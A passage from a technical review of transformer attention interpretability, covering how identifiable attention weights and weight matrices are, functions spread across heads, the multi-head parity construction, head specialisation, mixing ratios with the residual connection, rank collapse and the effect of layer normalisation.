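Random tables are a weak test, however, because they are almost certain to have high rank. Counting degrees of freedom gives a better idea of what the objection rules out. A score table of rank 64 on n tokens has 64(2n − 64) free parameters. The softmax ignores 64 of these, since adding the same vector to every key changes no weights. Reproducing the head's output at n positions imposes 64n conditions, which leaves 64(n − 65). For 128 tokens that is 4,032, compared with 8,064 if one allows any weights at all. So the restriction to real queries and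 keys probably halves the freedom at this length but doesn't remove it. (This is a heuristic count and not a proof. It also treats one input at a time, and a real model has to use the same matrices on every input, which is much more restrictive.)

By the same count, there seems to be no freedom left at any length if values are 64 wide and keys are 32 wide or narrower. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend narrower keys. They separately propose making every head's values as wide as the model and adding the outputs, which kept the weights identifiable up to about 380 tokens in their classifier. Neither change reduced accuracy in their tests. On film reviews, the standard design scored 0.803 with keys of width 64 and 0.884 with keys of width 1, while the version with wide values scored 0.877 and 0.888 at those widths. However, these were single-layer classifiers trained from scratch on simple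 tasks. A language model that has to distinguish thousands of relations between tokens would be unlikely to manage with keys of width 1.

### Which changes to the weight matrices make no difference?

The learned matrices aren't unique either, but the consequences are milder. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, start from the observation that a single head uses its four matrices only in two products. Leaving out biases, its scores depend on W_Q W_Kᵀ and its transformed values on W_V W_O. For any invertible matrix M, one can therefore replace

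W_Q with W_Q M, and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

and M cancels in the product. The same trick works for the value and output matrices. Every attention weight and every transformed value stays exactly as it was, on all inputs.

In a multi-head layer, each head has its own softmax, so mixing queries across heads would change their attention patterns. The freedom to change the query and key matrices without changing these patterns is therefore limited to one invertible matrix per head. Twelve heads of width 64 have 12 × 64² = 49,152 such free parameters, whereas a single head of width 768 has 768² = 589,824. Splitting a layer into heads constrains its matrices more, but makes the attention weights on long inputs less identifiable.

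The individual entries of a query, key or value vector therefore have no meaning of their own. Neither does the length of a value vector, because doubling W_V and halving W_O doesn't change the result. Norm-based analysis avoids this problem by measuring the norm of f(x), after the output matrix is applied. However, rotary position encodings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so they permit only matrices M that are compatible with the rotations.

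There is one important exception to the limit of one matrix per head. If two heads always have the same attention pattern α, their joint output is

Σⱼ αⱼ (f¹(xⱼ) + f²(xⱼ))

and only the sum f¹ + f² matters. One can move content from one head to the other, or add a vector to f¹ and subtract it from f², and the layer computes the same function. The sum of lengths can then take almost any value, while the length of the sum stays fixed.

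Karbevski and Mijoski also ask whether a model needs a query matrix. They show that changing the coordinates of the residual stream can turn W_Q into the identity, provided the neighbouring layers can absorb the change. Layer normalisation interferes with this, so their proofs for multi-head layers leave it out. This obstacle seems to matter little in practice. A GPT-style model with 117 million parameters and no query matrices, trained from scratch with normalisation and an adjusted scaling of the scores, matched the 124-million-parameter original.

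### One function, several heads

So far we have described a layer as a sum of heads, each with its own job. A model can also divide one job among several heads, and we may then miss that job if we study the heads one at a time.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied this in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first broke the residual stream into features, directions that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". For any pair of features, one at the attended token and one at the receiving position in the next layer, they computed each head's loading, which is its attention weight times the amount that its value and output matrices carry from the first feature to the second. The loading has the same form as the weight times readout from the single-head case, so it keeps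 its sign and can be summed over heads.

They also explained the weights themselves. A score is a dot product of two linear functions of the residual stream, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. (This covers the scores before the softmax. The competition between tokens comes afterwards, and the method doesn't automatically show which other tokens held a weight down.)

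One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts asked whether a banana is yellow, and the model answered "Yes". When "red" replaced "yellow", it answered "No". Different heads carried information from "banana" to the position of the colour word in each case. In what the paper calls concordance heads, the match between banana and yellow raises the attention score. In discordance heads, that match lowers the score and the mismatch with red raises it. The same heads showed this pattern with correct and incorrect sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one on the query side shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer to "No". An attention map averaged over all the heads could look much the same for both prompts, because it would show the colour word attending to "banana" each time.

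Such groups of heads can be fairly large. To stop the model from completing a sentence with a name it saw earlier, "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many if they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to measure how common it is for features to be spread across several heads. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features that could each use their own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. A second version, which tied every feature to a single head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features made less sense on inspection.

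Some features in the unrestricted version gave positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one. A single head cannot assign negative weights, but two heads can produce the same effect if one subtracts what the other adds. This is the same cancellation as in the toy example, but here it may serve a purpose.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that features extend across layers. A joint description of the values in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate descriptions. They present all of this as preliminary.

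It also doesn't show that functions are hidden in combinations of heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that they are, but report no confirmed example in a real language model. By their standard, a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when one looks at several together. The banana heads probably don't qualify, since scaling up the output of just one could flip the answer.

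A single head that performs several functions is easier to find than a single function spread across several heads. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three unrelated things: it connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and each line break to an earlier one. A head can do this alone because its output has many dimensions, so later layers can separate the three signals.

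### A function that no single head can compute

In small models, some functions provably require several heads. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, study one attention layer that reads a string of bits and answers yes or no, depending on whether a linear readout exceeds a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived most of the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them all.

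With one head, the readout is a ratio N/D. D is the sum of the exponentiated scores, and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by its token's readout. Each term depends on only one bit, so N and D are each a linear function of the bits plus a constant. Since D is positive, N/D > τ is equivalent to the linear condition N − τD > 0. A single head can therefore compute only whether a weighted sum of the bits passes a threshold. With H heads, multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial of degree up to H, which allows more complicated conditions.

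For functions that depend only on how many ones there are, Viswanathan and colleagues determine the exact number of heads. It equals the number of times the answer changes as the count of ones goes up from 0 to n. Parity, the question of whether the count is odd, changes its answer at every step and so takes n heads. Their construction gives the following solution for two bits, where s is the number of ones:

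| s | Head 1: −3.75/(s + 1) | Head 2: 8.75/(s + 2) | Constant | Total | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.75 | 4.375 | −1 | −0.375 | no |
| 1 | −1.875 | 2.917 | −1 | 0.042 | yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | 2.188 | −1 | −0.063 | no |

Each head can produce its contribution by attending to the current position as well as to the ones. The more ones there are, the less weight remains for the current position. As s increases, head 1's contribution rises steadily and head 2's falls, so neither head alone could separate odd from even. Parity appears only in the small difference between two large numbers. This matches an observation that prompted the research. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, parity was hard to decode from any one head but almost perfectly decodable from all of them together.

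### Why heads specialise or duplicate each other

Heads start from random matrices and take on different roles only through training. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse how this happens in a simplified layer that averages its heads' outputs. Each sequence is made of noise tokens, one of which also contains a signal, and the layer has to output that token. In one version of the task, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign varies from sequence to sequence.

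Learning happens in two phases. All the heads first align with the constant part, which is the easiest to find and pulls them in the same direction, so for a while they are nearly identical. They then separate, which they can do only because of small random differences that take time to grow. Exactly identical heads would receive identical updates and never separate. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the alignment began at around time 1 and the separation at around time 10. When there are more than two parts to learn, heads can specialise in several steps, and when there are more heads than the task needs, some remain redundant.

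Redundant heads hurt performance in this model. Each head's softmax weights must total 1, so a head that doesn't detect the signal in a given sequence still adds mostly noise to the sum. Sagitova and colleagues show that standard softmax is therefore not optimal for the task in general. A version that normalises over all the heads together can effectively switch off a head that has nothing to contribute, and it achieves the lowest possible error.

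Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, takes a more favourable view of redundancy, based on how many relations between tokens a layer can store. In Adler's main case, every token has exactly one correct target, so the layer doesn't need several heads to let a token attend to several others at once. If there are far more tokens than dimensions, the token vectors overlap, and the relations stored in a head interfere with each other. Spreading the relations over many small heads reduces the interference within each one, so for a fixed total key width, many narrow heads can store more relations than a few wide ones. Adler proves this for a layer that takes the highest score over its heads, and finds the same advantage in experiments with softmax and with a full transformer block on top of GPT-2's token vectors. In this account, storing an important relation in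 several heads can average out the noise.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of extra head. A head that repeats a signal with independent errors makes the sum more reliable, but one that misses the signal makes it less reliable.

Training doesn't have to give each head a separate role in either case, since the loss depends on the heads only through their sum. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* demonstrates this with transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent factors. The models kept the factors in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream, but the attention circuits did not have to be separate because the task fixed only the heads' combined contribution to each factor.

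### Shared keys and values

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when generating text. Each head keeps its own block of the output matrix, so if vⱼ is the shared value of token j, the contribution of that token through the whole group is

vⱼ (Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ W_Oʰ)

where h runs over the heads in the group. The heads can still attend to different tokens, and their contributions can still cancel. But they all draw on the same few numbers about each token. A change of weights that leaves one head's output the same will also leave the others' the same, because the condition Σⱼ δⱼ vⱼ = 0 no longer depends on the head. The matrices have less freedom too: any change to the shared keys requires a matching change to every query matrix in the group, so there is one free matrix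 M per group instead of one per head.

Sharing keys and values between heads can reduce accuracy, especially when all the heads use the same ones. Adler attributes this to having less room to store relations, which would explain why splitting the heads into several groups, each with its own keys and values, recovers much of the quality. Sharing also makes individual heads harder to simplify. When Li and colleagues gave fixed patterns to heads in a grouped-query model, they could discard those heads' query matrices but had to keep the shared key matrices, which other heads still used.

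## How much does attention add to what the residual connection already carries?

In the two-head example, the layer outputs (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1) at position C, all of it from A. The residual connection adds C's original vector, which we take to be (1, −1, 1, −1). The sum is (1.08, −1.08, 1.1, −1.1), so C's vector stays close to its original value even though 90 per cent of C's attention goes to other tokens.

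The mixing ratio measures this by dividing the length of what other tokens contribute to a position by the sum of that length and the length of what the position keeps of itself. A's contribution has length 0.181 and C's own vector has length 2, so the ratio is 0.181 / 2.181, or about 8 per cent. Attention rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal shares, so it would put the ratio at half of 90 per cent, or 45 per cent.

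### The mixing ratio in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this ratio in their 2021 study and measured it in 32 masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They tested five sizes of BERT, 25 copies of the standard-size BERT trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The texts came from Wikipedia, film reviews, news, and a collection of sentence pairs from ten domains.

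For position i the ratio is

rᵢ = ‖others‖ / (‖others‖ + ‖own‖)

where "others" is the sum of the vectors that all other tokens contribute through all heads, and "own" is the residual vector plus whatever the heads add from token i itself. Both are sums of vectors, so contributions that cancel don't count. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with four simpler measures that leave out some of the components. The table gives their results on Wikipedia in per cent, next to the values for our example:

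| Measure | Example | BERT, mean | BERT, range | RoBERTa, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 90 | 97.1 | 45.0–100 | 95.8 |
| Lengths, heads only | 100 | 85.2 | 4.9–100 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual at an equal share | 45 | 48.6 | 22.5–50.0 | 47.9 |
| Lengths, with the residual vector | 8.3 | 22.3 | 2.0–65.7 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, with the residual vector and layer normalisation | 8.3 | 18.8 | 1.3–61.3 | 16.2 |

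The third row is just half of the first, so it could not have shown that the true share is lower. Most of the drop comes from including the residual vector at its actual length. Layer normalisation lowers the ratio a little further in BERT but not in our example, where it divides both lengths by the same number. The other three datasets gave similar results.

If the attention output were as long as the residual vector, the ratio would be around 50 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why it is shorter. One is that the value and output matrices shrink their input. They added up the maps x → f(x) of all the heads in a layer and estimated how much the combined map changes the length of a random vector:

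‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ √(Σₖ σₖ² / d)

The σₖ are the singular values of the map, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a vector along its main directions. Averaged over layers, the estimate was 0.88 for the standard BERT and 0.80 for BERT-large, but 1.24 for BERT-mini and 1.86 for BERT-tiny. This fits the mixing ratios, which range from 15 per cent in BERT-large to 37 per cent in BERT-tiny.

The other reason is that, as we saw with a single head, large attention weights tend to fall on tokens with short transformed values, such as [SEP].

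A factor of 0.88 would by itself lower the ratio only from 50 to about 47 per cent. For the ratio to reach 22 per cent, the attention output has to be less than a third as long as the residual vector. The match between large weights and short vectors must account for some of the gap. Averaging probably does too, because the average of ten equally long vectors at right angles to each other is only 0.32 times as long as each of them.

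The ratio falls with depth. Its rank correlation with the layer number was −0.67 in the standard BERT and −0.98 in RoBERTa. The [MASK] token, which stands in for a hidden word, is an exception. In BERT's middle and later layers, its ratio was 19 to 30 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for all tokens. That makes sense, because a [MASK] vector starts out with no information about the missing word, so the information has to come from the context. For most other tokens, the training task amounts to reproducing the word that is already there, which a model can do by leaving the vector mostly unchanged.

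A low ratio in each layer doesn't mean that tokens stay separate through the whole model. What the residual connection preserves in layer 8 already includes the context that layers 1 to 7 mixed in. If each of 12 layers kept 81 per cent and these shares could simply be multiplied, only 8 per cent of the original would remain at the end. (They can't simply be multiplied, and the feed-forward layers also change the vectors, so this is only a rough guide.)

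### A residual vector that grows

All 32 models are post-norm encoders, which reset the length of the residual vector after every sublayer. In a pre-norm model the vector usually gets longer from layer to layer.

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much attention adds to the residual vector before training. It defines the amount of attention in a layer, s, as roughly the squared length of a transformed value divided by the squared length of the residual vector. In a post-norm model, s is the same in every layer. With the paper's starting weights it is 1/9, so a transformed value is a third as long as the residual vector. In a pre-norm model, the squared length of the residual vector grows roughly in proportion to the layer number l, so s falls as 1/l and the ratio of lengths falls as 1/√l. By this estimate, attention in layer 36 adds a sixth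 as much, relative to the residual vector, as attention in layer 1.

Trained models don't have to follow this pattern, because later layers can learn larger weights. In GPT-2 XL, a pre-norm model with 48 layers, the residual vector at every position except the first grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers grow at about the same rate, although attention's outputs grow more slowly after about layer 30. So a longer residual vector doesn't necessarily mean that later heads have less influence. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the residual vector gets shorter in places.

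A layer can make a vector 4.5 per cent longer by adding 4.5 per cent of its length in the same direction, or about 30 per cent at right angles. In GPT-2 XL the additions are too short to produce this growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the existing vector.

### Lengthening a vector or turning it

This distinction matters because adding to a vector along its own direction changes only its length, and the next normalisation removes that change. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split the update Δ that a sublayer adds to a residual vector z into a parallel and a perpendicular part:

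Δ = αz + Δ⊥, with α = (Δ · z) / ‖z‖²

so the new vector is (1 + α)z + Δ⊥. In our example, α is 0.09 and the update splits into

(0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1) = 0.09 (1, −1, 1, −1) + (−0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01)

The parallel part has length 0.18 and the perpendicular part 0.02. Attention therefore lengthens C's vector by 9 per cent but turns it by only about half a degree. An update of the same length at right angles to the vector would have turned it by about 5 degrees, and the mixing ratio would still be 8 per cent.

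He and colleagues found substantial parallel parts in the updates of pre-norm language models, at various depths. To see whether these matter, they rescaled the parallel and perpendicular parts separately in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba, and measured perplexity. Removing the perpendicular part of the attention updates raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing it from the feed-forward updates raised it by millions. Changes to the parallel part did much less harm, although they did more in the feed-forward layers than in attention.

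The parallel part still makes the residual vector longer, so later layers' outputs change its direction less. But the experiment suggests that a length-based ratio includes some attention output that matters little, and that for pre-norm models it would be better to measure the perpendicular part separately.

Mixing declines with depth in BERT, and may also do so in models that generate text. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, took a trained GPT-style model and, from a chosen layer onwards, suppressed what attention brings in from other tokens. The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed, though the effect varied greatly between tokens. But this is weak evidence about the later layers, since starting later also means suppressing fewer layers.

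### Rank collapse

Attention may still matter despite these low ratios, but a model made only of attention would fail. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) explains why. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over tokens, which makes the vectors more alike. Over many layers, they converge to the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank one.

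Dong and colleagues measure the distance from this state by subtracting one shared vector from all tokens, chosen to leave as little as possible, and taking the size of the remainder. We will call this the spread. For one head without a residual connection or a feed-forward layer, they prove that

new spread ≤ c × (old spread)³

where c depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. If c is 1 and the spread starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Over L layers the exponent is 3 to the power L, so the collapse is doubly exponential.

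The cube appears because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Fixed weights would only shrink the spread by some factor per layer. When the tokens are nearly alike, their queries are too, so every position gets nearly the same attention weights and nearly the same average. The score differences that still distinguish one position's weights from another's are proportional to the square of the spread, and multiplying by the spread of the values gives the cube.

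Adding heads doesn't prevent this. Dong and colleagues expand a network of L layers with H heads into a sum over paths, where a path passes through one head in each layer. There are Hᴸ paths, but each one collapses faster than their number grows. (The guarantee holds only if the weights and the initial spread are small enough, although in experiments collapse also occurred outside this range.)

A residual connection lets a path skip a layer. The number of paths that pass through exactly l heads is then

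(L choose l) × Hˡ

In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, about 9 trillion paths pass through a head in every layer, 144 pass through only one head, and one skips every head. This last path carries each token's original vector unchanged, so it preserves the differences between tokens. But Dong and colleagues prove only that some choices of weights keep the tokens' vectors from collapsing into the same vector. One such choice sets all the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. They leave open how different the vectors must remain in a realistic network.

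When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token representations rapidly collapsed in all three. The feed-forward layers didn't prevent this, but this wasn't a fair test of them, because without the residual connections they received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

They also trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and then made predictions using only paths of a given length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The path that skips every layer had no useful information about the task, probably because it contains nothing from other tokens. So the preserved vector kept the tokens distinct, but attention added the information needed for the answer, and both are compatible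 with a small mixing ratio.

### What masks and normalisation do to the collapse

Dong and colleagues considered full attention, in which every token can attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the analysis to masks. Tokens still collapse exponentially if there is at least one token whose information can reach all the others, directly or over several layers. In a left-to-right model the first token has this property. The upper bound on the spread after t layers is proportional to

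(1 − εʳ)^(t/r)

where ε is the smallest attention weight that the mask permits and r is the number of layers that information needs to get from the best-placed token to all the others. With a causal mask r is 1. If each of 128 tokens can attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours, r is 64, so the bound falls much more slowly. In BERT without its other components, narrower masks did slow the collapse.

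Wu and colleagues show that layer normalisation can keep tokens from collapsing towards a common vector, but only with some value matrices. If the matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still collapse exponentially. Dong and colleagues had argued that normalisation plays no role, because rescaling vectors can't raise the rank of the matrix they form. That is true, but rescaling might still stop the tokens from reaching a common vector.

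Their counterexample uses two tokens with vectors of length 1, and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, wa + b), with w = 2. The first token is at (0, 1), where it stays, and the second is at (−0.5, −0.866). Their average is (−0.25, 0.067), which the value matrix turns into (−0.25, −0.433). This points in the same direction as the second token but is half as long. Normalisation restores its length to 1, so the second token returns to where it started and can stay there through any number of layers. Without normalisation, the second token would enter the next layer at half its length, the first token would dominate the average, and the second token's direction would change.

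Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through variants of BERT. In randomly initialised models, adding normalisation to pure attention was enough to keep the spread of the token vectors well above zero. In trained models, normalisation worked together with the other components, and residual connections without normalisation made the spread unstable in deep layers. In the complete BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, the matrix of token vectors kept its full rank, although the vectors grew more similar with depth.

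The strength of the residual connection also affects whether collapse occurs. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) multiplies the residual vector by a constant λ, which is 1 in a standard transformer, and derives values of λ that, together with normalisation, prevent collapse over any finite number of layers.

The position of the normalisation determines how quickly tokens converge. In an idealised model that treats depth as continuous time t, *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) finds that the variance V between token directions shrinks at a rate proportional to V in post-norm models, which gives exponential decay, and to V/t in pre-norm models, which gives only power-law decay. If the constants are 1, then between t = 1 and t = 10 the variance falls to about 0.0001 of its starting value with post-norm and to 0.1 with pre-norm. The slower pre-norm convergence is expected from Wang and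 colleagues' estimate that pre-norm attention adds less and less relative to a growing residual vector.

Wang and colleagues found that in untrained 48-layer language models, attention spreads its weight almost evenly over all earlier tokens, which makes the tokens' vectors more alike from layer to layer. When they subtracted this even component from the attention weights, the similarity stopped rising. Some of their post-norm models collapsed during training and did not recover, because hardly any gradient reached the earlier layers that could have separated the tokens again. The collapsed models did little better than predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone.

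### When a head repeats the token's own value

The mixing ratio treats both the residual vector and a head's attention to the token's own position as what the token keeps. But what a head adds from other tokens can also be similar to what the token already has. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) measured the cosine similarity between a head's output and the token's own value in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The average was high and tended to rise with depth. Zhai attributes this to heads putting fairly large weights on the current token and to the values of different tokens tending to point in similar directions.

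Zhai considers this overlap wasteful, since the residual connection already carries the token's information to the feed-forward layer. Exclusive self attention removes it. If yᵢ is the weighted sum of values in a head and vᵢ the token's own value, the head passes on

zᵢ = yᵢ − (yᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

Exclusive self attention removes more than the token's attention to itself. Suppose the token's own value is (1, 0) with a weight of 0.2, and another token's value is (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 0.8. The head's sum is (0.68, 0.64), which exclusive self attention reduces to (0, 0.64). Of the 0.68 removed, 0.2 came from the token itself and 0.48 came from the other token.

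When Zhai trained models with this change, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.26 points at 0.7 billion parameters, 1.03 at 1.3 billion and 1.36 at 2.7 billion. Loss improved more on longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens, the longest tested.

These gains don't show that the high similarity itself was a sign of waste. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, asked how much similarity one would find anyway. They compared each head output with the value of a randomly chosen earlier token as well as with the current token's own value. Over 5,408 heads in nine models, this comparison accounted for 48 to 63 per cent of the similarity. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.340 with the token's own value and 0.198 with a random earlier one. So about half of the effect comes from values being generally alike. (An earlier token's value is also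 part of the head's sum, so some similarity to it is to be expected.)

The remainder seems to be specific to the token's own value. In models with grouped-query attention, the head output's similarity to the token's value was above this baseline within the head's own group, and lower for a neighbouring group.

Basavaraj and Kumar also tested whether removing an arbitrary direction would improve training. They trained three versions of a 51-million-parameter model, each with the same eight random seeds: a standard version, one that could learn how much of the own-value direction to remove, and one that could learn how much of a fixed random direction to remove. Removing the own-value direction lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats, whereas removing the random direction made no detectable difference. The choice of direction therefore matters, but the gain is tiny at this scale, and the model learned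 to remove only part of the own-value component.

He et al. found, however, that removing it from two Qwen3 models that had already been trained lowered their average scores over seven benchmarks by 8 to 10 points. When they kept the token's direct contribution and removed only the part of the context's contribution that pointed the same way, the average fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model and at most 0.1 in the larger one. In the numerical example, this version keeps (0.2, 0.64).

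Trained models appear to depend on attention from a token to itself, even though the residual connection carries the same token. The residual connection carries xᵢ, whereas the head adds f(xᵢ), a transformed version that later layers may have learned to use. A model trained without this attention can presumably learn to compute the transformation in its feed-forward layers. The similarity score is also a poor predictor of how much removing this component from a head affects the loss. When Basavaraj and Kumar removed it from one head at a time, the correlation between a head's similarity and the effect on the loss was 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M.

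### Learning what the residual path carries

In everything so far, the residual connection has had a fixed weight of 1. Some newer designs learn it instead. Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel streams and learn how to mix them at each layer. Attention residuals go further and let every sublayer choose from the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, write the input to a sublayer as

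Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ, with αᵢ = softmax over i of q · RMSNorm(sᵢ)

Here s₀ is the token's starting vector, the other sᵢ are the outputs of earlier attention and feed-forward layers, and q is a learned query. The attention is over layers at one position, rather than over positions in one layer as in ordinary attention.

The single query gives all dimensions of the vector the same routing weights. Luo and colleagues split it into several heads, so that different parts of the vector can draw on different layers. They trained all four designs on the same data and compared the validation loss:

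| Parameters | Standard residual | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals | Multi-head version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |

All three learned designs did better than the standard residual connection, which suggests that a fixed sum isn't the best way to carry information through the layers. The small differences between the last two columns are less certain because each figure comes from one training run. On a second dataset, the single-query version did worse than the standard connection at a billion parameters, while the multi-head version still did better.

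The weights αᵢ in these models are an incomplete record of which earlier layers each sublayer used. Like attention weights over tokens, they leave out the lengths of the vectors, because the softmax computes them from normalised vectors while the sum applies them to the original ones.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested how well routing weights predict causal effects in two models with 600 million parameters each. One had learned its routing weights in training. The other was an ordinary transformer loaded into the same architecture, with routing weights set by a fixed formula that didn't depend on the text. Both had to look up a value in a short list of pairs and choose it from four options. They chose correctly 54 and 56 per cent of the time.

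The ordinary model produced routing weights that one could plot like any others, with 84 per cent on the current state, but they reflected only the formula. In the model with learned routing, Javadov blocked one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

| Source | Weight, attention | Drop, attention | Weight, feed-forward | Drop, feed-forward |
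|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either type of sublayer. For the feed-forward layers, the starting vector had less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect, and almost all of the starting vector's effect was in the first third of the model. The last completed block had a weight of nearly 0.1 but no detectable effect.

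Blocking a route and rescaling the others shows how much the model relies on that route, not what information the route carries. The last completed block, for example, may contain useful information that the model can also get elsewhere. Javadov tested only one model with learned routing, on 200 artificial prompts, so the routes may play different roles in other models.

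## What does layer normalisation do to attention patterns and token contributions?

Attention changed the residual vector at position C from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (1.08, −1.08, 1.1, −1.1). In a pre-norm model, the next sublayer receives a normalised copy of this vector. The new vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.09, so with a gain of 1 the copy is (0.99, −0.99, 1.01, −1.01). The old vector would have given (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next sublayer receives almost the same input as it would have without the attention update.

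Normalisation in this position limits what the attention weights can depend on. Normalisation after a sum instead rescales everything the tokens and heads have contributed.

### Attention weights depend on direction, not length

Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so layer normalisation cancels the scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. A pre-norm head therefore computes its queries, keys and values from the direction of the mean-subtracted residual vector, not its length.

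Normalisation prevents attention from sharpening just because the vectors have become longer. Without it, doubling all the vectors would quadruple every score. In the first toy case, the scores of 1.39 and 0 would become 5.55 and 0, changing the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.996 and 0.004. Residual vectors in GPT-2 XL grow nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so without normalisation the same query and key matrices would produce scores more than 20 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

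The gain and bias don't add anything that the head's own matrices couldn't do. Write x̂ for the residual vector after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The query is then

(x̂ ⊙ γ + β) W_Q + b_Q = x̂ (diag(γ) W_Q) + (β W_Q + b_Q)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. The first bracket on the right is a fixed matrix and the second a fixed vector, so one can store them as a new query matrix and a new bias and drop the gain from the formula. The same works for keys and values. Anyone who inspects W_Q directly should do this first, because the gain can make a row of the matrix matter much more or much less than its entries suggest.

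Folding is this easy only in a pre-norm model, where only the sublayer receives the normalised vector. In a post-norm model, the normalised vector also continues along the residual connection, which has no matrix to absorb the gain.

Mean subtraction also folds into neighbouring matrices, as we saw earlier. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) uses this to reduce both layer normalisation and RMSNorm to a single operation, division by the standard deviation. No matrix can replace this division, because normalisation maps x and 2x to the same vector, while a matrix maps 2x to twice its output for x.

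Leaving out biases, the score after folding is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ / (s(xᵢ) s(xⱼ) √d_k)

where W combines the folded query and key matrices. The two standard deviations play different roles. The one at the attending position, s(xᵢ), divides all the scores in a row equally, so a larger value flattens the attention weights without changing their order. The one at the attended token, s(xⱼ), differs from token to token and can change which of them gets the most weight. It also divides the token's value, and therefore scales directly what the head adds. This may be why Heimersheim found GPT-2 more sensitive to a frozen scale on the value side than on the query and key side.

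Kamath and colleagues explained attention weights by splitting each score into one term for each pair of components. Dividing by the standard deviations also complicates this method. The product xᵢ W xⱼᵀ still splits, but both standard deviations depend on all the components, so changing one component rescales every term.

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, avoided the problem by leaving normalisation out. They trained small transformers to match one-dimensional images of two objects with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19", and wanted to separate the effects of content and position on the attention scores. The split was exact in a one-layer version without normalisation or feed-forward layers. One term, which pairs the content at the attending position with the location of the attended object, rose steadily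 from left to right. Setting it to zero reduced left-right discrimination to about chance. For models with normalisation, they offer only an approximate split.

### Equal attention and selectable keys

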